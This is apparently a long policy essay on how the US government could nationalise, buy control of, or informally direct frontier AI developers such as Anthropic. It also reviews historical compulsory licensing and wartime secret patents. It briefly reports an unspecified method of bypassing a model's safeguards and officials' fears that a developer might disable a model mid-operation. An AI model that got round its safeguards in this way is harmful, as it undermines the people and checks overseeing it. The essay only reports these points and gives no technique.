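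Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code is in effect a standing compulsory licence for patents. The federal government and the contractors it authorises can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can't get an order to stop them, but can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation", which is often a royalty. The section has a similar rule for copyright, so it would cover code that the government already had. But it does not oblige anyone to hand anything over, and it does not apply to trade secrets, which are most of a frontier developer's intellectual property.

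### Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking

Senator Sanders's plan would avoid paying compensation by calling the transfer of shares a tax. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues that this fails because stock is private property, and seizing half of it is a taking just as seizing half a house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking where a landlord had to allow a cable company's equipment on a small part of a roof. If the word "tax" made a difference, he says, the government could take over a home by levying a tax payable in the right to use the land. He adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and that control is a large part of ownership.

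The bill puts into practice an idea from *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the tax scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They argue that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of Chesapeake Bay. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see no reason to treat company shares differently.

The raisin case weakens their argument. A federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent of it in one season, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court called this a taking, and it discussed the oyster case. Under Maryland law the oysters had originally belonged to the state, the packers had not disputed the state's power to tax them, and the law had set the charge at a tenth of the shells or their cash value. Shares in Anthropic never belonged to the state,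 and Sanders's moral argument for a public claim on AI doesn't give the Treasury title to them.

The bill's mechanism gives its defenders a better argument. The growers gave up raisins they already had, whereas the AI companies would issue new shares and existing shareholders would keep all of theirs. A court might consider that a real difference. It might also conclude that, because the new shares would halve every existing stake, the government had taken the other half indirectly.

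Congress could strengthen the bill by charging a tax in money and letting companies pay it in shares, since courts hardly ever treat an ordinary money tax as a taking. But the Constitution also requires a "direct tax" to raise money from each state in proportion to its population, and *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (Glogower, 2024) warns that the modern Supreme Court's approach to this rule could block a federal tax on wealth. If a tax on companies' value had to raise $7 trillion under this rule, about $13 billion would have to come from Vermont, which has about 0.2 per cent of the population and hardly any AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call their tax an excise, a tax on an activity, which need not be proportional to population. That description becomes harder to defend the more the tax depends on what a company is worth.

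Somin probably has the stronger argument about a compulsory transfer of half the voting stock. His case would be weaker against a transfer at a lower rate, in non-voting shares, with a real choice to pay in cash. If the government lost in court, the transfer could still go ahead, because the Constitution permits takings as long as the government pays. But the Treasury would then owe the full value of the shares in the public wealth fund, about $7 trillion.

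In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that the best reason for the plan is control rather than money. He would therefore give the government a golden share, a single special share with power over important decisions. This would give the state control at a lower cost than taking half the company. Britain kept shares like this in the utilities it privatised, and the US government has one in US Steel.

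### What control of Anthropic would cost

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares, each worth $2. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or 51 per cent for $102 million, which would be enough to replace the board and the executives. The remaining shareholders might sue on the ground that the government had in effect taken their shares too. They would have a good case if it shut the company down, but a weaker one if the business carried on much as before.

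A third method may be to seize only the shares that carry control, because many technology companies separate votes from profits. Anthropic separates them to an unusual degree. A trust would hold a Class T share, which appoints a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders would hold a Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only these two shares.

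He wrote just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, when it hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The table applies each method to that valuation, assuming all ordinary shares carry equal votes.

| What the government seizes | Price for the imaginary company | Price for Anthropic at $1.4 trillion | Share of Anthropic's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ordinary shares | $200 million | $1.4 trillion | 49.9% |
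| 51% of the ordinary shares | $102 million | $714 billion | About 25% |
| The control shares only | It has none | Unknown | 50.1%, and the power to appoint most of the board |

The obvious methods of taking over a company don't work at Anthropic. Even if the government spent $1.4 trillion to buy every ordinary share, the founders would still win every vote.

A court could justify awarding a few million dollars or many billions for the control shares, so the amount is very hard to predict. Porcaro expects it to be more than nothing but far less than the value of the company. Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20 to 40 per cent above the market price to gain control, and a premium of 25 per cent on $1.4 trillion would be $350 billion. But those buyers pay the premium because they expect larger profits, and these two shares bring none. The trust would lose its power to hold Anthropic to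 its mission, which matters a great deal to the trust but has no obvious price.

Ordinary shareholders might also be entitled to compensation. Porcaro thinks their case is surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and because its prospectus warned that the trust might act against investors' interests. This slightly underrates their case, since they accepted the risk that the trust would put principle ahead of their returns, but not that a government would use the company for military purposes. They could point to *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a mine owner for losses caused by a government wage order. The government had seized coal mines during the Second World War to end a strike. The sum was only about $2,200, but the same principle could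 be costly at a company that loses billions.

Anthropic has gone public since Porcaro wrote, and its market value has swung widely. The final offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares reached $114.99, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Five days later they touched $75.61, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). They closed on 4 December at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). On the same share count, that makes the company worth about $1.7 trillion. The cost of buying out the shareholders would have varied by some $700 billion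 depending on when in those first few days the government acted. For now, Anthropic is nowhere near the failure that would trigger Schneier's rescue.

Other developers have similar weak points. OpenAI's parent nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the stock but appoints the whole board, so whoever controlled the nonprofit would control the company. The founders and other leaders of Alphabet, Google's parent, hold shares with ten votes each, though a government that seized those shares would also gain control of Google's search engine and Alphabet's other businesses, as well as Google DeepMind. A state that gained control of several developers in this way could order them to pool their research, and so form a single project without buying out the shareholders.

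### Buying the chips instead of the companies

A government could also leave the companies in private hands but ensure that only its own project has enough compute for frontier training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that existing emergency powers might let the president direct computing resources to a national project. This would amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the government could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

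If courts upheld the powers, this might be the cheapest method of all. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year. A firm called Omnia, which had a contract to buy some of that steel at a good price, asked for compensation. The Supreme Court refused in 1923 because, it held, the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A developer whose chip order went to a government project could expect to be refused compensation too. The government would have to pay the chipmaker, but it would get the chips in return.

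Seizing the chips that developers already have, however, would be a taking, so the companies could go on training for some years with ageing equipment. Better methods would partly make up for the equipment's age. If those methods kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a company with a tenth of the project's compute would reach the project's present level in about 27 months, provided that it discovered the improved methods too. The project's lead would be long but temporary, and would protect it only from developers who depend on the same chipmakers.

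All four American companies could survive this. They would keep their weights, secrets and customers, and might stay profitable for a while, but the only frontier developer would belong to the state.

### If the researchers leave

If the government seized a whole company, it would immediately have a working model, the code and data behind it, and the contracts with customers and suppliers. It might not have many data centres, because AI companies rent much of their compute. It could not make anyone work there, because the Constitution forbids forced labour. It could sue former employees for taking trade secrets to a rival, but not for using their general skill and experience, which are much of what makes them valuable.

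Buying all the shares would make employees more likely to leave. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in stock, which employees receive over several years if they stay. A government that paid full price would turn their holdings into cash just when it most needed the employees, and it would need another way to keep them. Schneier would offer civil-service pay and let those who don't like it go elsewhere. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year. He could offer more and still follow his national laboratory model, because contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories and their employees are not civil servants.

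Working conditions might matter as much as money. Belfield says that protecting a project against foreign intelligence services would require windowless rooms, no personal phones, limits on foreign travel, and investigators asking about finances, drugs and sex. Some facilities admit only citizens. He expects such rules to damage recruitment and slow research, although he favours the project. The government could impose the same rules on private companies, so these problems are not unique to public ownership. But researchers who dislike the rules can move to a less secure company only if one still exists. A single project would therefore have less trouble keeping researchers than a state company with three private rivals, although some might prefer to retire or go abroad.

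If the key people did leave, the government would own a very good model that would slowly become an ordinary one. That might be enough for someone who, like Ackerman, wants to keep a particular system out of private hands. It would be a poor result for anyone who wanted the state to lead the field, and the government would pay the same price either way.

### The bills after the takeover

A government that bought a frontier AI company would also have to fund it after the purchase. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 but lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year. Much of that loss was a one-off charge, so it is a poor measure of what the company spends in a normal year. The share sale, which raised about $81 billion, is a better guide to how much money the company needs. That sum equals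 some 40 per cent of the $200 billion that Schneier gives as the federal government's entire research and development portfolio.

The sums are likely to grow. In 2024, Belfield projected that within a decade a single frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the cluster to run it on would cost about ten times as much. Private investors pay for this now because they hope to own part of something enormously valuable. After a full nationalisation, the money would have to come from customers, taxes or government borrowing, and Congress would have to approve much of it in competition with everything else it funds. Belfield's partnership is partly a way around this problem, since it would spread the cost among several governments and let the companies keep making a profit, which would give them a reason to invest.

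Schneier hopes to cover computing costs by running data centres as utilities that charge for their services. This would work well enough for answering customers' questions, because many separate sites can share that work. It would suit frontier training less well if regional ownership scattered the chips. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train across separate sites as in one place. A national laboratory would want one very large cluster, and the region that owned it would have considerable power over the laboratory.

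Seizing only the control shares would not avoid these costs for long. Anthropic would still need to raise money for its next cluster from investors who had just watched the government gain control of the company without buying them out. They would demand a much lower price for new shares or refuse to buy any, and the government would then have to pay for the cluster itself.

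## Directing the companies without owning them

When a government directs a frontier AI company without owning it, the company's investors still pay for the next computing cluster. The company keeps its weights, secrets and profits, while officials influence who may use a model, on what terms and how soon. In 2026 the US government tried all three kinds of influence without owning a share in any frontier developer.

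### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman would use to take over AI companies, mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. If the president considers an order necessary for national defence, a company has to accept it and fill it first. The government pays for what it gets, so the Act doesn't allow the confiscation that Ackerman wants. The Act also allowed the president to requisition property until 1953, when Congress let that power lapse.

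A priority order for an existing service is fairly simple. If a developer had too few chips to serve everyone, the military's requests would go first. An order for something the developer refuses to sell is harder. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), demanded that Anthropic let the military put its Claude models to "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts his warning that he might otherwise use the Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it serve the military without restrictions.

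Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so the military could have used the same model without them. But the regulations under the Act let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms for military use had always included both limits. The government could reply that this rule covers price and payment, and doesn't let a supplier decide how an army uses what it buys.

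An order to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis. The regulations also let a company refuse to supply something it doesn't make, and a Claude without its trained refusals would arguably be a new product. The statute is broader, because it covers anyone the president finds capable of the work. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. But model weights, unlike ventilators, might be speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. If courts decided that weights are speech, an order to change how a model answers could violate the First Amendment.

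The Act covers products and the technical information that goes with using them. That could include model weights, especially since Anthropic already delivers finished models to run on government systems. The Act fits algorithmic secrets less well, because a customer can use a model without knowing how the company trained it. No court has settled either point. A government that relied on the Act might therefore get a company's current model but not the methods needed to build its successor.

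The government has had more success using the Act to get information. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in 2025. A company can challenge such a demand in court, but wilfully disobeying it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Congress also has some control, because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

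### The Department of War and Anthropic

After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, the opposite of declaring it essential. The label is meant to exclude suppliers who might sabotage military systems. No American company had received it before (Mayer Brown, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, 2026).

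Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Applied literally, this ban might have destroyed Anthropic, because it rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts.

The government issued the formal designation in two letters under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. One of the laws, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that Anthropic did not fit this description. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth's boycott.

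The government's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum. Officials at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but they dropped this argument once it was clear that the company cannot access a model after delivering it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

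The other law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic can't switch off a delivered model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the judges thought the military could not keep using an old version for ever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that manipulation requires deception and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

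Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reasoning officials could find a supply-chain risk at any of them. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

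The label is limited as a means of control because it takes Claude away from the military, whereas a priority order would have secured its use. It puts pressure on a company only if the government can do without the product, and the government plainly wanted this one. In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws in software.

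### Who may use a new model

Mythos also led the White House to get involved in decisions about releases. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI ran a comparable scheme, and at that stage the developers chose the recipients.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. In an earlier draft the limit was 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out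 that selected partners may then get the model before everyone else, so the public can wait longer than 30 days. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. The Cairo Review traces the decision to a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which Amazon apparently told officials about. The government told Anthropic to deny the models to foreign nationals, according to *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026). In practice the whole public lost access until the government lifted the controls at the end of June.

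Export controls restrict knowledge without transferring it, much as wartime secrecy orders did with patents, and courts would rarely treat a temporary restriction as a taking. They are hard to challenge because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agency decisions. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so a strict order could stop a developer's foreign researchers from working on its models. But the controls do little about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication they can work only at a few chokepoints.

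OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It said the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after officials had approved it. A week later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House would use a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle to decide which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied this, saying decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

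Later evidence mostly supports CNBC. A nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued to see the rules, and on 30 October the government sent it a list of the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 28 messages to AI developers, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists. Apparently, developers propose customers and officials clear them. This gives the White House less power than if it wrote the lists itself, but is hard to reconcile with the official's denial.

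### Licensing without a licensing law

The rules are in a seven-page document, the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the White House finished around 1 August but has not published. A foreign policy expert quoted in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the secrecy "baffling".

Adam Conner made the fullest case against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but that developers who had watched Anthropic lose two models could hardly treat the next request as optional. In October he wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In it, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing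 models with foreign governments.

The legal basis is just as obscure. When Protect Democracy asked for it, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May and withheld that too. A developer that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court. Courts do sometimes treat an official request as a command. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court accepted that informal government pressure to put military orders first could excuse an aircraft maker's late deliveries to an airline, though this protected the manufacturer only from its customer and not from the government.

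Early legal opinion on the June order was divided. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on executive discretion and avoided both formal rule-making and the courts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, saw the beginnings of a workable system and objected only that it was not mandatory. A mandatory rule could address both concerns, because it would bind developers more tightly while letting them read its terms and challenge it in court.

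On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

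The Accord covers every American frontier developer, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The government could penalise it only through other powers, such as export controls or the withdrawal of government contracts. Companies with the most to lose from offending the White House therefore have the strongest reason to keep their commitments.

### How China directs its companies

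The Chinese government has less reason than the American one to nationalise AI companies because it already has more ways of directing them. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, purchases by state-owned companies, the allocation of compute, and informal instructions through the Communist Party. Since 2023 companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. This requirement is much closer to an ordinary licence than anything in the United States, and its rules are public.

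The state also has influence over staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The American government could not easily do that, and would find it even harder to stop researchers from changing jobs. But The Cairo Review argues that compulsion has limits there too. China's leading developers depend on talented engineers, open research and room to experiment, so a company that answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to compute.

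On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the government issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

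The American controls in June cut foreigners off from using the models. The Chinese draft would let them remain customers while making it harder to move the underlying technology out of the country. The draft would protect intellectual property with less loss of sales, but it would do little about a model that anyone could use to cause serious harm by typing a request.

### Who gains

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers compete fiercely, even though the state directs them and can stop any of them from releasing a product. The American measures haven't reduced the number of developers so far. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but an injunction protected it from most of those actions, and its share sale in November went ahead. The greatest threat to it was the boycott, which might have left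 the United States with three frontier developers if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's words to the letter.

Secret rules give established companies some advantage over newcomers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, though Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. A developer that hasn't read the rules can't plan its releases around them, and may learn of them only when officials ask it to delay a release.

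But the framework applies only to the most capable models, so a start-up with a weaker one is exempt. It mainly burdens the leading companies, and newcomers would face it only as they approached the frontier. By then they would have spent billions on compute, a cost that keeps out far more competitors than the seven-page framework does.

Unequal treatment of the leading developers could matter more. Suppose one developer has a model ready two weeks before its rival. If the government delays both models for 30 days, the first developer keeps its two-week lead. If it delays only the first, the rival releases its model 16 days before the first developer does. Conner worries that a president could use this power to help a company in which his family had invested. There is no sign of that in the first two cases. Anthropic's models were off the market for about 18 days, and OpenAI's general release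 came 13 days after its limited one. Anthropic still fared worse, because it had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

Officials also choose among customers. A bank that gets a model like Mythos early can find and repair its own security flaws weeks before a competitor can. Conner gives the example of the White House clearing the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, for early access before an election. The list of partners is secret, so an excluded organisation could not easily find out that officials had favoured its rival.

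Some of the benefit may go abroad. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that this was "how you lose the AI race", since other countries would not follow American rules. The Cairo Review expects unpredictable controls to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive to foreign governments and companies. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and the American government cannot withdraw copies that users already have on their own computers.

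Controls on release also leave a developer's own programmers free to use a new model to build the next one while customers and smaller rivals wait. Delaying release can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability without slowing the research that produced it, and may widen the gap between the leading developers and everyone else.

### Soft nationalisation or ordinary government?

The Cairo Review describes soft nationalisation in three stages. The government first monitors developers through reports and tests. It then gains a say over some training runs, releases and users. Finally, it brings developers into military and intelligence work, including classified projects, and gets priority access to their computing capacity. The United States has largely reached the first stage and part of the second, and the NSA's use of Mythos has some elements of the third.

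Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. Governments test medicines and aircraft before companies can sell them, and any buyer may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to drop Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise saw a dispute over a contract term that the military considered essential. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that developers were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures, as companies in many industries do.

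The comparison with medicines fails on procedure. A drug company can read the law, learn why a regulator refused its product, and appeal, whereas an AI developer faces a secret framework with an undisclosed legal basis and knows what happened to Anthropic. This gives officials more freedom than most regulators have, even if they use it for sensible tests.

Soft nationalisation therefore fairly describes what has happened to the release of the most powerful American models, but not yet to the companies as a whole. The companies still decide what to train, whom to hire and how to raise money, and no official has made one of them share its secrets with another. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Such a law would give the government firmer control over releases than it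 has now and make that control much more like ordinary regulation.

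## What happened when governments opened or sealed inventions

Governments have gone further with older industries than with AI, forcing owners to open their inventions to rivals and ordering inventors to keep theirs secret. Economists have since measured the effects, mostly by counting patents.

### German chemistry after the First World War

Between 1900 and 1910, German companies obtained about 70 per cent of American patents on synthetic organic compounds, which include many dyes and drugs. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress confiscated every American patent that belonged to an enemy. The Chemical Foundation then licensed the patents to American companies at less than the market rate, and several companies could license the same invention.

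Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 chemical patents into the patent office's 7,248 narrow subclasses. American companies had taken licences in 336 of these. They compared the change in American patenting in those subclasses with the change in the others, to cancel out anything that helped the whole chemical industry, such as tariffs or better scientific training. A subclass with a licence gained 0.151 more American patents a year than the others, an increase of about a quarter relative to the post-war average of 0.619, though Moser and Voena settle on 20 per cent as their overall figure.

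French inventors, who could not use these licences, did not patent more in the same subclasses, so a general boom in those fields is unlikely to explain the increase. The size of the effect is less certain. Many patents belong to several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted only the main one, the increase fell to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

The increase in patent applications also came late. American companies had taken out most of the licences by 1922, but the largest effect began only around 1928. Patents are supposed to explain how to make an invention, but many of these contained little of the necessary information. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia gave exact temperatures and pressures but left out details of the catalyst, and American companies needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Du Pont had trouble making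 indigo, and its first batches came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents, but still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that invention rose by 30 per cent at the German companies whose patents the Americans had licensed, contrary to drug companies' argument that compulsory licensing discourages the original inventors. The estimates in an earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), varied widely with the method. Comparing fields of chemistry gave an increase of 28 per cent, or 17 per cent if only patents that their owners renewed for at least five years counted. Comparing companies gave 91 per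 cent, or 35 per cent when the data stopped in 1924, before the largest companies combined into IG Farben. German patenting fell in azo dyes, the field with the most licences.

The most likely explanation is that new American competitors pushed the Germans to invent more, since the increase was largest in fields where there had been little competition. But the Germans had lost only their American patent rights. They kept their patents at home, their factories and their chemists, and they knew the confiscation resulted from a war rather than a permanent policy. A developer that had to share its AI methods, by contrast, would compete with the recipients in every market and would expect to have to share any methods it developed later.

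### The Bell System in 1956

AT&T's Bell System provided most American telephone service, made its own equipment and ran Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied for it, and the case ended in 1956 with a much milder settlement. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

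In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents of other owers from the same year and technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Other companies' citations of the two groups moved together until 1954. Over the next several years, Bell's patents received 17 per cent more of these citations than their matches. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the difference, with an increase of 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies.

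In telephone equipment, the market that the lawsuit was meant to open, there was no increase. Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's technology for free and still have no customers. In AI, the equivalent obstacle is more likely to be compute, which a licence to use another company's methods does not provide.

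In 1952 AT&T began to license its transistor patents and held symposia to teach the buyers how to use them. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that both the licences and the teaching helped the transistor spread, while a later cut in royalties did not speed this up further. Winthrop had the patents and machines but nobody to teach it how to use them. A government that wants AI companies to share their methods should therefore care less about the licence fee than about getting the engineers to explain those methods.

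Bell itself produced fewer inventions that built on its patents, but the decrease was smaller than the increase at other companies. Regulators allowed Bell to earn a set return on its capital, a guarantee that no frontier AI developer has. That return protected Bell's research budget, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In 1940 Congress let the patent office order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Applicants could offer an invention to the government and ask for payment, but they could not appeal the order, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed an invention under order risked two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force.

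Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared companies by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government made secret. Allowing for pre-war records, a company that had all its applications in a field made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a company that had hardly any made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points in the late 1940s and 40 points in the late 1950s. Large companies, and those with government research contracts, showed no clear effect.

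Some of the small companies may have been leaving these fields anyway. Gross's estimate for them was already negative in the late 1930s, though too imprecise to prove a trend. Others may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is less likely to be the main explanation, because large companies should have been the quickest to switch to trade secrecy, and they changed least.

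Most orders ended on the same day, which let Gross measure the effect of secrecy on later inventions. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared both with public patents from the same year and technology. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions made three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the country of a generation of follow-up inventions, but other inventors took up the ideas once they were public.

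Secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross followed 1,143 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Terms from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but printed texts can't show whether spies obtained them.

The patent office can still issue secrecy orders, but it did so for only 1,171 of 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. These orders would be a poor tool for controlling AI because they require a patent application, and a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file one for them.

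### A whole field in state hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for making that material or for atomic weapons, with just compensation for the owners, and banned new ones. For patents with other uses, the commission could order compulsory licences at a reasonable royalty. The Act also restricted information about weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power from the moment anyone produced it, even if no one had applied for a patent, unless the commission released it. Under this rule, which lawyers call "born secret", a physicist who worked out a bomb design without any government documents would have had no right to publish it.

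The Act gave the state a monopoly on the field but did not put all the work in one place. Companies such as General Electric ran government plants under contract. In 1952 the commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with the original one at Los Alamos. So a state monopoly can contain rival teams, though the commission paid for both laboratories and could have closed either.

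The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the wartime project before the Act existed. The Act also ended most of the wartime cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The US government's monopoly on reactors ended in 1954, when Congress let private companies own them under licence because it wanted those companies to invest in nuclear power. Nobody can say how fast nuclear power would have developed without the Act.

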